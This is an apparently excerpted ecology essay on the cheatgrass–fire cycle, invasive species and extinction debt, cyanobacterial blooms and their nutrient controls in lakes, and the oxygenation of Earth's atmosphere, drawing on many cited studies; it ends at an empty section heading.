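Sagebrush shrubland in the western United States used to burn rarely because there was little to carry fire from one plant to the next. *Refining the cheatgrass–fire cycle in the Great Basin* explains that shrubs and clumps of perennial grass competed for scarce water and left bare ground between them. Cheatgrass (*Bromus tectorum*), an annual grass from Eurasia, fills these gaps. It competes with native plants for water but is best known for making the land around it burn more often.

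### The loop between grass and fire

*Biological Invasions by Exotic Grasses, the Grass/Fire Cycle, and Global Change* (D'Antonio and Vitousek, 1992) describes how invading grasses can promote fires that help them spread. Cheatgrass usually germinates in autumn and grows mainly in early spring, before most native plants do, so it takes up soil water before they can. By early summer it has set seed and died. Its dead stems form a continuous layer of fine, dry fuel that carries fire across ground where bare patches would once have stopped it. Fire kills big sagebrush, the main native shrub, which may take many decades to recolonise. Cheatgrass grows back from seed within a few years, uses the water and nutrients that the shrubs no longer take up, and supplies fuel for the next fire.

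Mack and D'Antonio (1998) identified 14 separate cases in which invading grasses had made fires more frequent or more intense. To measure the effect for cheatgrass, Bradley, Curtis and colleagues (2017), in *Cheatgrass (Bromus tectorum) distribution in the intermountain Western United States*, combined satellite images with 11,307 field records. They estimated that cheatgrass covers at least 15% of the ground across 210,000 square kilometres, nearly a third of the region they mapped. They then compared this land with the rest of the region:

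| | Cheatgrass cover of at least 15% | Less cheatgrass, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Land that burned in 2000–2014 | 10.7% | 5.2% |
| Land that burned more than once | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Fires that people started | 74.5% | 27.1% |

Cheatgrass may not have caused the whole difference in burning. It often grows beside roads, railways and power lines, where people also start fires. The map and the fire records cover the same years, so some land may have cheatgrass because it burned.

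Even at the higher rate, with 10.7% of the land burning in 15 years, fires would take about 140 years to burn an area equal to the whole. Sagebrush that needs several decades to return would usually have time to recover. Some places burn much more often than average, but heavier invasion did not seem to make fire much more likely. About 13% of the surveyed squares with 1–5% cheatgrass cover burned, and the share was statistically similar in squares with more cheatgrass. Repeated fire alone therefore does not seem to explain why the grass dominates so much land.

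### Dominance without fire

Smith, Allred and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Fire needs annual grasses more than annual grasses need fire*, using yearly satellite maps of the Great Basin, the dry region centred on Nevada. By 2020, annual grasses dominated about 20% of its rangeland. Field crews had visited 2,632 plots on land that the maps classed as newly dominated. Introduced annual grasses typically covered 43% of the ground there, and in three-quarters of the plots they covered more ground than any other kind of plant. This is much weaker dominance than *Gilbertiodendron* has in its stands, and it is shared by a group of species, of which cheatgrass is the most widespread.

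Between 1994 and 2020, the area these grasses dominated grew by about 66,000 square kilometres. About 77% of this growth was on land that had not burned in the ten years before the grasses took over. Where they took over after a fire, they had usually been abundant already. Before the fire, annual plants covered an average of 12.3% of that land, compared with 6.6% of the burned land that the grasses didn't take over.

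The grasses did not need fire to stay dominant either. Smith and colleagues found 4,229 square kilometres that annuals dominated in the early 1990s and that did not burn afterwards. Annuals still dominated 91% of that area around 2020.

Land that hadn't burned in ten years may still have burned earlier, and its shrubs may never have recovered. Takeovers without fire were also less lasting, since 62.5% of that land reverted at least once, compared with 41.4% of the land that had burned. Much of the reverted land must have been taken over again, because unburned land still accounted for most of the net growth. *Research gaps limit understanding of invasion‑fire cycles* (2025) still treats the importance of fire in driving plant invasions as an open question, but fire seems to speed up takeovers rather than being necessary for them.

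Decades of uncontrolled grazing around 1900 had already helped the grasses spread. Heavy grazing weakens native perennial grasses and damages the crust of living organisms that protects bare soil. *Modeling cheatgrass distribution, abundance, and response to climate change* estimates that climate change has also already expanded cheatgrass's potential range by 10–17% at low and middle elevations. In Chesson's terms, these changes could have raised cheatgrass's competitive ability relative to its rivals.

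### Why removing the grass may not restore the shrubs

Sagebrush recovers much more slowly than cheatgrass. *Invasive grass influences on the fire cycle and treatment effectiveness* (Costanzo and Munson, 2026) reviewed 204 articles and found that treated cheatgrass returned to its pretreatment level within three years. Herbicides worked better than other treatments, and repeated or combined treatments often helped. Still, managers would have to suppress cheatgrass for decades to give sagebrush time to return.

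The shrubs also need a source of seed. In 2024 the House Draw Fire burned a strip of Wyoming about 16 km wide and nearly 100 km long. WyoFile's *Inside Wyoming's fight against cheatgrass* reports that the fire removed almost all the sagebrush from about 400 square kilometres. Killing every cheatgrass plant there would not replace the lost shrubs, and seed from survivors might have to travel far.

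Prevention matters more because the change is hard to reverse. In *A regional simulation modeling framework for evaluating invasive annual grass management*, Orning, Tarbox and colleagues (2026) simulated a strategy that concentrated treatment on moderate and heavy infestations. The strategy reduced complete conversion to annual grass but didn't keep the grasses out of the best remaining sagebrush.

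Native plants have declined a lot but have not disappeared. *Negative Effects of an Exotic Grass Invasion on Small-Mammal Communities* surveyed 70 sites and found less shrub cover and lower plant diversity where cheatgrass was denser. However, native species are still easy to find in the area of the House Draw Fire.

### How many introduced species spread

Cheatgrass, Nile perch and Argentine ants are well known because they took over, so they are a poor guide to what introduced species usually do. A common rule of thumb, the tens rule, predicts that about 10% of introduced species establish lasting wild populations and that about 10% of those, or about 1% of all introduced species, spread widely. Jeschke et al. (2012) describe a longer version that starts when species are transported and applies the same 10% to each successive step.

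The rule fits some groups badly. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that about half of the introduced vertebrates established themselves and about half of those spread, which is about a quarter of those introduced. That figure may be too high, because people often don't record failed introductions. It is also weak evidence about plants.

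The best available figures for plants measure harm instead of spread. They come from the 2023 assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity. IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts* gives more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide, of which more than 3,500 have documented harmful effects. The share with documented harmful effects is about 6% for plants, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates, according to YubaNet's *Invasive alien species pose major global threats to nature*. Some harmful species have probably escaped notice, but a species can do harm without coming close to dominating a landscape, so takeovers as large as cheatgrass's must be rarer than these figures.

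### Extinctions from predators and from competitors

IPBES's *Invasive alien species affect protected areas and most natural ecosystems* reports that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only driver in 16%. These are percentages of extinctions, so they don't measure how likely a given invasion is to cause one. Islands account for 90% of the documented global extinctions involving invasive species, according to IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands*.

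Invasive species often harm natives by competing with them, but competition is a much less common cause of extinction. According to IPBES, competition accounts for 24% of the harm invasive species do to natives, and predation for 18%. Yet *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* cites evidence that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to cause extinctions. It also reports that invasive species are a listed driver for 261 of 782 extinct animal species and 39 of 153 extinct plant species. The plant figure isn't limited to competition, because introduced animals also eat native plants. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (Downey and Richardson, 2016) found no extinction of a native plant that was entirely or directly attributable to alien plants.

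In the *New York Times* (Zimmer 2008), the ecologist Dov Sax offered this explanation for the difference: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor wins only where conditions suit it, so its rivals may survive on poorer soil or in a different climate. A predator such as the Nile perch can follow its prey into many places where a competitor would not win. A disease can also eliminate a vulnerable species if a more tolerant host keeps the disease circulating. In Hawaii, for example, introduced mosquitoes carry avian malaria, which has devastated the native honeycreepers. Many of the surviving birds live on high, cool ground where the disease spreads poorly.

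Sax and Steven Gaines examined six islands and island chains in 2008. Introduced plants had become established there at a steady pace for two centuries, and total diversity had doubled. If the islands had been full, each newcomer would have had to replace a native. Instead, the islands gained far more species than they lost, which is strong evidence that introduced plants do not usually eliminate native ones across a whole island.

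But an island's species count doesn't show changes in abundance. A native plant that once grew everywhere and now grows on one hillside still counts as one species. A single site can also lose many of its native species. Downey and Richardson describe a New Zealand site invaded by the vine *Clematis vitalba*, where researchers could no longer find 24% of the native plant species after 26 years. All the tall tree species were still there, but 37% of the herbaceous species were missing.

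### Extinction debt

The surviving natives may also be dying out too slowly for anyone to have noticed. Gilbert and Levine (2013), in *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, argue that invaders can doom native plants to extinctions that take hundreds of years. Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt.

Gilbert and Levine worked in a Californian reserve where introduced grasses had confined native wildflowers to small, scattered patches. According to Live Science's *Survival Odds Grim for Native Plants Fighting Invaders*, they sowed native species among introduced and native grasses, then used the results to model the plants' long-term survival. The seedlings generally did poorly among the introduced grasses. The natives did better on rocky ground, mainly because the invaders did badly there.

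In the model, invasion shrinks these refuges, so each produces less seed and is more likely to lose its population. It also makes the ground between them harder for seeds to cross, so they are less likely to restart a population that has died out. The species eventually goes extinct if new populations appear more slowly than old ones disappear.

To see how slowly a native plant can disappear, suppose a wildflower has 100 populations. Each year 2% of them die out and the plant founds new ones equal to 1.5% of the current number, so the total falls by 0.5% a year. It takes about 140 years to halve and more than 900 years to fall to a single population. After 30 years, 86 populations remain, and the species looks fairly secure.

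This is a serious objection to reading survival as coexistence, but survival doesn't prove an extinction debt either. Without measurements, anyone could describe any surviving species as doomed. Gilbert and Levine's timescale of centuries is also a projection, which assumes that the invasion stays as harmful as it is now. Some invasions become less harmful. Cohen (2013), in *Impacts of Plant Invasions Lessen Over Time*, reports that D'Antonio returned to grass-invaded sites in Hawaii after two decades and found that the effects had diminished.

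### Telling coexistence from slow exclusion

The most direct test is to follow many populations of a native plant after the invader has stopped spreading, and count local extinctions and new populations. The two species can coexist in the region if new populations at least replace lost ones when the native is scarce, but the native will eventually disappear if losses consistently exceed gains. This applies the test of growth when rare to populations instead of individuals.

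Telling a declining species from a stable one takes a lot of data. In the example above, 30 years of observation would be expected to record about 56 extinctions and 42 new populations, and chance could fairly easily produce a difference of that size in a stable species. Buried seeds also make this harder, because some can survive for centuries after the last visible plant has died. Sowing the native in invaded ground shows sooner whether it can survive there, but not whether the refuges exchange enough seed to sustain the species.

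Comparing places with different histories can give an earlier warning. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* examined 147 remnants of European grassland. The number of specialist, long-lived plant species matched the past landscape better than the present one, which suggests some species had yet to disappear. Short-lived butterflies showed no such lag over about 40 years.

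The equivalent for an invasion would be to compare sites that are equally invaded but were invaded at different times. Downey and Richardson cite a South African study along these lines, in which many groups of native plants were absent from the oldest stands of the introduced tree *Acacia saligna*. This fits a continuing decline, although the older stands may also have been denser, and some of the missing plants may have survived as seed.

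## Cyanobacterial blooms in lakes

Cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae, are bacteria that photosynthesise. Most lakes contain some, mixed with diatoms (algae with glassy shells), green algae and other phytoplankton. In nutrient-rich lakes they sometimes multiply until they outweigh the rest of the phytoplankton and turn the water green. Ecologists call this a bloom. Unlike cheatgrass, which can hold ground for decades, cyanobacteria can take over a lake in weeks and lose it by winter, so researchers can watch the same takeover succeed or fail many times.

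Western Lake Erie has a bloom every summer, mainly of *Microcystis*, a genus whose cells clump into floating colonies and often produce a liver toxin. The US ocean and weather agency, NOAA, tracks it by satellite. According to NOAA's *2025 Lake Erie Harmful Algal Bloom Seasonal Assessment*, the 2025 bloom covered about 1,060 square kilometres at its peak, or roughly 4% of the lake. NOAA scores each bloom by its biomass during the peak 30 days. The 2025 bloom scored 2.4, which counts as mild, down from 4.2 in 2024. NOAA's *Moderate harmful algal bloom predicted for western Lake Erie* (2026) classes scores above 7 as particularly severe. The 2026 bloom covered about 980 square kilometres in early September, according to NOAA's *Lake Erie Harmful Algal Bloom Forecast* (2026).

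Floating colonies of cyanobacteria can make up most of the phytoplankton in a bloom. Gobler, Famularo-Pecora and colleagues (2026) sampled dense blooms in Lake Erie and five lakes in New York State for *Nitrogen Fixation Associated with Microcystis Colonies Promotes Harmful Cyanobacterial Blooms*. On average, cyanobacteria accounted for 87% of the chlorophyll, and floating colonies made up 88% of the cyanobacteria. By that measure, the colonies were about three-quarters of all the phytoplankton.

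### What feeds a bloom and what decides the winner

A bloom needs enough nutrients to feed a dense population, and conditions in which cyanobacteria, rather than diatoms or green algae, get most of the benefit from those nutrients.

Phosphorus and nitrogen from farmland and sewage mainly affect total growth. NOAA predicts the severity of each Lake Erie bloom from the usable phosphorus that the Maumee River carries into the lake between March and July. NOAA's *Western Lake Erie HAB Seasonal Forecast* (2026) predicted a severity score of 3.5 for 2026. Nutrients can also influence which species dominates, because cyanobacteria that can fix nitrogen from the air have an advantage when the water has plenty of phosphorus but little nitrogen.

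Warmth speeds up growth in general, but it also favors many cyanobacteria, which do best at temperatures too high for most diatoms. It also creates a warm surface layer that is less dense than the cooler water below and mixes poorly with it.

Calm water mostly affects which organisms dominate. *Microcystis* cells contain gas-filled structures that make them buoyant, so in calm water they float up into the light and shade everything beneath them. Strong wind removes this advantage by mixing the cells down into the water. In its Lake Erie forecasts, NOAA assumes this happens when winds exceed 15 knots (28 km/h).

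Grazing usually favours cyanobacteria too. Water fleas and other small animals eat single-celled algae easily but struggle with large colonies and long filaments of cyanobacteria, some of which are toxic. They therefore tend to eat more of the competing algae than of the cyanobacteria.

### Competition for light

When nutrients are plentiful, phytoplankton compete mainly for light. A species' critical light level is the lowest light at which it can sustain itself. In well-mixed water, where every cell drifts between the bright surface and the dark bottom, ecologists measure this level at the bottom once the species has grown as dense as it can. The species with the lowest critical level should win in such water because it keeps growing after its rivals have stopped, and its shade leaves them with less light than they need.

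Huisman, Sharples and colleagues (2004), in *Changes in turbulent mixing shift competition for light between phytoplankton species*, modelled this contest for Lake Nieuwe Meer in Amsterdam. In their model, a cell that receives light I grows at the rate

p(I) = p_max × I / (H + I)

Here p_max is the fastest possible growth rate and H is the light level at which growth reaches half that rate. A cell that stays at one depth and has a loss rate of L breaks even when the light level I = LH / (p_max − L). *Microcystis* has a p_max of 0.008 per hour and an L of 0.004, while the lake's diatoms and green algae have a p_max of 0.050 and an L of 0.006. H is 40 micromoles of photons per square metre per second for both. *Microcystis* therefore breaks even at a light level of 40 and its rivals at about 5.5. Even without any plankton, the lake's murky water would reduce the light from 350 at the surface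 to 40 at a depth of 3.6 metres and 5.5 at 6.9 metres.

Going by these numbers, *Microcystis* should lose if mixing carries all the cells up and down together. But *Microcystis* floats up at 50 cm an hour, while the diatoms and green algae sink at 5 cm an hour. In calm water it sits on top and shades the others, so it doesn't need to tolerate shade. An earlier model by Huisman (1999) predicted that changes in mixing would cause abrupt switches from one dominant species to another, with little coexistence in between.

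### Stirring a lake in Amsterdam

*Microcystis* dominated Lake Nieuwe Meer almost every summer during the 1980s and early 1990s. The local water authority could not cut the nutrient supply much because the lake is connected to the city's canals. In 1993 it began stirring the lake instead, by pumping air through seven perforated tubes just above the bottom.

Huisman and colleagues measured how turbulence changed in 2002, when the air was off from 19 July to 7 August. They expressed turbulence as a diffusivity, the rate at which stirring spreads material up and down. In their model, the winner changed at a diffusivity of 3.4 cm² per second, and the two competitors coexisted only in a narrow band around that value.

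| | Air off | Air on |
|---|---|---|
| Average diffusivity (cm² per second) | 0.17 | 5.1 |
| Approximate time for stirring to move a cell through 18 metres, the lake's average depth | 220 days | 7 days |
| Predicted winner | *Microcystis* | Diatoms and green algae |
| Observed summer plankton | Almost entirely *Microcystis* (as in 1990) | Mostly diatoms and green algae (from 1993) |

*Microcystis* takes about 36 hours to float up through 18 metres of water. In the model, it dominates if mixing the water over that depth takes more than about seven times as long. Pumping air into the lake reduces the mixing time to about five times as long, so *Microcystis* cannot stay at the surface.

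The dominant plankton changed in the first summer of stirring, although the lake was still saturated with nutrients. This is strong evidence that calm water had determined which plankton dominated. However, there was no unstirred lake for comparison, and the plankton records come from different years than the turbulence measurements. The stirring was also only just strong enough on average, and it varied so much that it was well below that level in parts of the lake.

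The model predicts that diatoms and green algae could have grown well in the unstirred lake without *Microcystis*, so their scarcity before 1993 looks like competitive exclusion through shading. It is less clear whether competition also caused *Microcystis* to decline once the lake was stirred. The model predicts that those conditions were close to the limit of what *Microcystis* could survive even alone, so stirring might have almost eliminated it without competition.

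Competition for light does not always leave a single winner, because species can use different colours. Stomp and Huisman (2007) describe earlier work in which red cyanobacteria won in green light and green cyanobacteria won in red light, but both persisted in white light. Using different colours reduces niche overlap, as eating different foods would.

### Lakes with two possible states

Filamentous cyanobacteria, which grow as long threads, can dominate shallow, murky lakes because they tolerate shade better than other algae do. They also make water murkier than other algae do for the same amount of phosphorus, so once they are abundant they maintain the shade that favours them. Scheffer, Rinaldi and Mur modelled this feedback in *On the dominance of filamentous blue-green algae in shallow lakes* (1994) and published a fuller version with colleagues in 1997.

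For illustration, suppose that filamentous cyanobacteria win wherever murkiness exceeds 120 units. Other algae produce one unit of murkiness for each microgram of phosphorus per litre, and the cyanobacteria produce two. A lake full of other algae stays that way until phosphorus exceeds 120 micrograms per litre. Once the cyanobacteria take over, murkiness doubles, and phosphorus must fall below 60 before the other algae can win again. Between 60 and 120, whichever group already dominates stays dominant.

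This is a priority effect, and it could explain why reducing nutrients often fails to end cyanobacterial dominance. It also suggests a cheaper remedy. If a lake is in the range where either state can last, flushing it once with clear water might tip it into the other.

Records from two shallow Dutch lakes fit the model. *Cyanobacterial dominance in the lakes Veluwemeer and Wolderwijd, The Netherlands* covers 1969 to 1996. Filamentous cyanobacteria made up nearly all the summer phytoplankton when phosphorus exceeded 200 micrograms per litre, and they virtually disappeared at 50 or below. Between those levels, their dominance could be either high or low. Two stable states would produce this pattern, but so could differences in weather or between the lakes. A better test would be to flush some lakes with phosphorus in this middle range, leave similar ones alone, and see whether the change lasts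 for several years.

A bloom collapses seasonally because conditions become unfavorable, and it can return the next summer when they improve. Lake Erie's 2025 bloom began in early July, peaked in late August and shrank rapidly in early September. A weak remnant lasted until cooler weather and stronger winds ended it in late October. In 2026 the bloom had shrunk by early October. Windsor News Today's *Weakened algae bloom now present in western Lake Erie* (2026) reports that forecasters attributed this partly to falling temperatures.

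A lake whose bloom collapses every autumn may not have escaped cyanobacterial dominance, because the bloom can return the next year. The same nutrients and weather could produce a new bloom each year, so its return doesn't show that the lake is stuck in one of two states. In Lake Erie, the large difference between the 2024 and 2025 blooms suggests that each year's conditions matter a great deal.

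Some blooms last much longer. *Dynamic Responses of Endosymbiotic Microbial Communities Within Microcystis Colonies* describes one in Lake Agawam, a small lake in New York State. The bloom was already dense when sampling began on 8 May 2017, and it lasted until the end of December. *Microcystis* had the largest biomass of any cyanobacterium in every monitoring sample.

### Fertilising Lake 227

The experiment on Lake 227, a five-hectare lake in north-western Ontario, most clearly separates total growth from competitive success. Researchers have fertilised the lake since 1969, keeping phosphorus roughly constant while reducing nitrogen in two steps. *Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input* (Schindler, Hecky and colleagues, 2008) reports on the first 37 years.

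| Years | Nitrogen added per year | Phosphorus added per year | Nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–74 | 249–308 kg | 21–25 kg | None detected |
| 1975–89 | 110 kg | 20–24 kg | Dominant every July and August |
| 1990–2005 | None | 24–32 kg | More than half of phytoplankton biomass every year except 1996 |

Nitrogen fixers became numerous within weeks of the first cut in nitrogen and came to dominate, but average phytoplankton biomass did not differ significantly between the three periods. The fixers also seem to have helped a competitor, *Limnothrix redekei*, a cyanobacterium that cannot fix nitrogen. It tended to increase after the midsummer bloom, probably by using nitrogen that the fixers had added to the lake.

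The exception in 1996 came from a change in the food web. Researchers had added pike in 1993 and 1994, and the pike ate all the small fish. Without those fish, a large water flea, *Daphnia pulicaria*, multiplied and grazed heavily on the phytoplankton. Phytoplankton biomass fell to about a sixth of its long-term average, and nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria became too scarce to measure, although the phosphorus supply had not changed. The *Daphnia* declined the next year, and the nitrogen fixers became dominant again. The cyanobacteria's resistance to grazing therefore has limits, perhaps because enough grazers can eat young colonies before they grow too large to be eaten.

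### Phosphorus alone, or nitrogen too?

Schindler and colleagues concluded that lake managers should focus on phosphorus, because cyanobacteria can make up for missing nitrogen by taking it from the air. *Biological Nitrogen Fixation Prevents the Response of a Eutrophic Lake*, by Higgins, Paterson and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion from 46 years of data. An experiment in nearby Lake 226 also supports this. Researchers divided the lake with a plastic curtain and added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus to only one, which developed large blooms of nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria. *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series* reports that the lake returned to its earlier chemistry and mix of algae within a few years after fertilisation stopped, so the bloom had not permanently eliminated its rivals.

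Schindler (2016) reviewed long-term studies from Europe and North America and again argued for controlling phosphorus alone. Paerl (2016) argued for controlling both phosphorus and nitrogen, partly because nitrogen fixation cannot always supply all the nitrogen a lake's algae need.

Andersen, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Nitrogen fixation may not alleviate stoichiometric imbalances that limit primary production*, tested that claim in 12 enclosures, each three metres across, in Mississippi ponds. All 12 received the same amount of phosphorus for three years, but nitrogen varied among four levels. At the lowest level, fixation supplied 53–74% of the nitrogen in the suspended matter, depending on the year. Even so, chlorophyll averaged only 16–18 micrograms per litre, compared with 39–71 at the highest level. It was not significantly higher than in the unfertilised ponds. Fixed nitrogen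 did not build up from year to year.

Schindler and colleagues had argued that enclosure experiments miss slow processes, such as the return of nitrogen from the lake bed. Andersen and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving their enclosures open to the air and the sediment, but their three-year experiment was still short compared with the Lake 227 record. Schindler and colleagues had also warned against using chlorophyll to measure biomass. They had found that algae contain less chlorophyll when nitrogen is scarce, so it can exaggerate the loss of biomass. However, the effect was modest in Lake 227 and probably cannot explain a two- to fourfold gap.

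Two other studies support controlling nitrogen. In *Nitrogen reduction rapidly reverses eutrophication in shallow phosphorus-rich lakes and reservoirs*, Scott, Andersen and colleagues (2025) stopped adding nitrogen to enclosures but kept adding phosphorus, and found that the enclosures recovered rapidly. Shatwell and Köhler followed Lake Müggelsee in Germany for 37 years as its supply of both nutrients fell. Summer blooms of cyanobacteria declined, and the change did not favour nitrogen fixers. Because phosphorus also fell, we cannot tell from this case how much nitrogen control alone would have achieved.

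The evidence for phosphorus control is strong, but Lake 227 doesn't show that nitrogen control fails everywhere. Lakes differ in how much nitrogen their cyanobacteria can fix and how quickly the lakes lose it. The dispute is mainly about how much phytoplankton a lake will support. Even if fixation fully replaces the missing nitrogen, as it seems to in Lake 227, it may favor different species from those that dominated before.

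### What dominates a bloom

Cyanobacteria are too varied to treat as one competitor. *Microcystis* benefits from calm water, shade-tolerant filamentous types benefit from murky water, and *Aphanizomenon*, the main nitrogen fixer in Lake 227, benefits when nitrogen is scarce. Cyanobacteria could therefore dominate a lake continuously while one of these groups displaced another.

Strains of a single species also compete with each other. Van de Waal, Verspagen and colleagues (2011), in *Reversal in competitive dominance of a toxic versus nontoxic cyanobacterium*, grew a toxic and a nontoxic strain of *Microcystis aeruginosa* together in the laboratory. The toxic strain won when carbon dioxide was scarce, because it could grow at lower concentrations. The nontoxic strain won when carbon dioxide was plentiful and light was scarce, because it needed less light. A dense bloom can use up much of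 the carbon dioxide in surface water and darken the water below, so its growth may change which strain has the advantage. A bloom could therefore look stable in a satellite image while one strain was replacing another.

The cells in a *Microcystis* colony share a layer of mucus with communities of other bacteria that differ from those in the surrounding water. *Microcystis* cannot fix nitrogen, yet its blooms can last a long time in water with little usable nitrogen. Gobler and colleagues found that nitrogen fixation inside the colonies supplied an average of 18% of the nitrogen they took up (range 1–76%). The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an assumed conversion from a chemical test. Adding ammonium, a form of nitrogen that algae can use directly, reduced fixation in the colonies by 50–85%. The other bacteria therefore seem to contribute most when other nitrogen is scarce,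 and some of the success credited to *Microcystis* may be due to the colony as a whole.

The method of counting can change which organism appears dominant. In Lake Agawam, Gobler and colleagues found that a tiny cyanobacterium, *Pseudanabaena*, accounted for 76% of the cyanobacterial DNA sequences from the colonies. But a *Microcystis* cell has about 50 times the volume of a *Pseudanabaena* cell, so *Microcystis* probably made up most of the biomass.

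## Cyanobacteria and the oxygenation of the atmosphere

Cyanobacteria that dominate a lake in summer usually lose that dominance by winter, but their ancestors oxygenated the atmosphere, a change that has lasted more than two billion years. The dominant type in this case is a metabolism, photosynthesis that uses water, which now feeds organisms as different as bloom-forming cyanobacteria and oak trees.

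### Electrons from water

Photosynthesis uses light and electrons to build sugars from carbon dioxide. The older forms, called anoxygenic, get their electrons from hydrogen gas, hydrogen sulfide or dissolved iron, and release no oxygen. Cyanobacteria take electrons from water instead, and release oxygen as waste.

Water is hard to split. Splitting it takes two photosystems working together, while anoxygenic photosynthesis needs only one, as *Cyanobacteria in Sulfidic Spring Microbial Mats Can Perform Oxygenic and Anoxygenic Photosynthesis* explains. A photosystem is an assembly of proteins and pigments that captures light energy. At least eight major groups of bacteria have a photosystem of one type or the other, but only cyanobacteria combine the two to make oxygen, according to *Exploring the Origins and Evolution of Oxygenic and Anoxygenic Photosynthesis*.

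The extra machinery lets cyanobacteria take electrons from water, so they never run short of them, whereas hydrogen, sulfide and iron reach sunlit water only as fast as volcanoes, hot vents and currents supply them. Yet some evidence of oxygen production is up to a billion years older than the first large rise of oxygen in the air. Ozaki, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Anoxygenic photosynthesis and the delayed oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere*, note that scientists widely assume cyanobacteria took over soon after they evolved.

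### When oxygen reached the atmosphere

Geologists call that rise the Great Oxidation Event. Before it, rivers laid down grains of pyrite and uraninite, minerals that oxygen breaks down. Such grains are rare in later rocks, where beds of rust-red sediment become common. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021) lists these among several independent signs of the change.

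Sulfur isotopes give the most precise date for the rise of oxygen. Ultraviolet light breaks up sulfur dioxide from volcanoes and sorts the isotopes in an unusual way. In air without oxygen, the products reach the ground as different compounds with different mixtures of isotopes, and rocks preserve the difference. Oxygen turns nearly all the sulfur into sulfate, blending the mixtures and erasing the signal. *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth* (Kasting and Ji, 2025) puts the oxygen level needed to erase it at about a hundred-thousandth of today's, while other researchers put it at a millionth. Chemists still disagree about how the sorting works, but the signal almost vanishes from rocks younger than about 2.3 billion years.

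The latest dating, in *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth’s Great Oxidation Episode* (2026), puts the first rise in oxygen at about 2.43 billion years ago. It is less clear when oxygen became permanent. *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* describes South African rocks in which the sulfur isotope signal of low oxygen stops about 2.32 billion years ago but reappears at times until about 2.2 billion. Oxygen may have fallen again, or weathering may have carried sulfur from older rocks into younger ones. In *Reconciling discrepant minor sulfur isotope records of the Great Oxidation Event*, Uveges, Izon and colleagues (2023) found barely any global trace of such recycling, so the signal probably records the air of its time. In *Rapid timescale for an oxic transition during the Great Oxidation Event*, Wogan, Catling and colleagues (2022) used a model of the atmosphere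 to show that large swings in oxygen are physically possible.

### The age of the new metabolism

Cyanobacteria must have been making oxygen before it built up in the air, but estimates of how long before differ by hundreds of millions of years. Fossils do little to narrow the range, because the oldest undisputed cyanobacterial fossils are about 1.88 billion years old, roughly 550 million years younger than the start of the buildup.

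Rock chemistry suggests an earlier date. Kasting and Ji cite chromium and molybdenum isotopes as evidence that some oxygen was present 3 billion years ago. They find stronger evidence from about 2.7 billion years ago, when nitrogen, carbon and sulfur isotopes all change. Some organic carbon of that age contains so little carbon-13 that it had probably passed through bacteria that use oxygen to consume methane. However, other researchers have discredited the supposed molecular remains of oxygen producers from the same period. *An abiotic source of Archean hydrogen peroxide and oxygen* proposes a non-biological source of early oxygen, which could explain some faint traces.

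A third method, the molecular clock, uses the number of differences between two groups' genes or proteins to estimate when the groups separated. *Timing the evolution of antioxidant enzymes in cyanobacteria* (Boden, Konhauser and colleagues, 2021) estimates that cyanobacteria separated from their closest non-photosynthetic relatives 3.3–3.6 billion years ago. An earlier study, which used different fossils and a different clock model, put the separation at 2.5–2.6 billion years ago. Even a precise date would not establish when oxygen production began, because the cyanobacterial line could have started splitting water long after it separated. *The Archean origin of oxygenic photosynthesis and extant cyanobacterial lineages* (Fournier, Moore and colleagues, 2021) dates the last common ancestor of living cyanobacteria to more than 2.5 billion years ago under several readings of the fossil record.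 That ancestor presumably made oxygen, so this is better evidence of a gap between the start of oxygen production and the oxygenation of the atmosphere, though the gap may have been short.

Estimates of when organisms first used oxygen conflict. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* dates the origin of the enzymes that bacteria use to respire oxygen to after that event. Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2025), in *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*, infer that an ancestor of cyanobacteria could already use oxygen well before the event. This ancestor may have lived on traces of oxygen from non-biological sources, so the finding doesn't establish when organisms began producing oxygen.

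The evidence that cyanobacteria were producing oxygen 2.7 billion years ago seems the most solid, because several independent chemical records change at about that time. It implies that nearly 300 million years passed before oxygen built up in the atmosphere. The delay could have been two or three times as long, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### Where the first oxygen went

Respiration and decay consume most of the oxygen that photosynthesis releases. A surplus remains only if some organic matter is buried before it is eaten or decays. On the early Earth, chemical reactions then removed the surplus. Oxygen reacted with volcanic gases, with methane, which was probably more abundant in the air than it is now, and with the large amounts of iron dissolved in the deep sea.

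These sinks removed oxygen quickly. Kasting and Ji describe a model atmosphere with about 1,000 parts per million of methane. When modellers added oxygen nearly as fast as all plants and algae do today, the air at ground level held only about one part per million of oxygen, and a typical oxygen molecule lasted about four hours. Cyanobacteria could therefore have lived in local "oxygen oases" in lakes and coastal waters, with plumes of oxygen that faded downwind, while the rest of the atmosphere stayed almost free of it.

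For oxygen to build up, production had to rise or the sinks had to weaken. Olejarz and colleagues list several ways the sinks may have weakened, including hydrogen escaping into space, volcanic gases becoming less reactive as more volcanoes erupted on land, and hot vents releasing less iron. They also describe a feedback that could have made the change abrupt. Oxygen in the upper air forms ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that drives the reaction between oxygen and methane. Once there was enough oxygen to make an ozone layer, the methane sink weakened and more oxygen remained in the air.

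An early start may even have lengthened the delay. Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, simulated different starting dates and found that oxygen took longer to build up in the atmosphere when cyanobacteria began making it earlier. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* attributes this to life in the oases, which took up phosphorus arriving from the land and carried it into the sediment, leaving less to support later growth.

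### Competition for phosphorus and light

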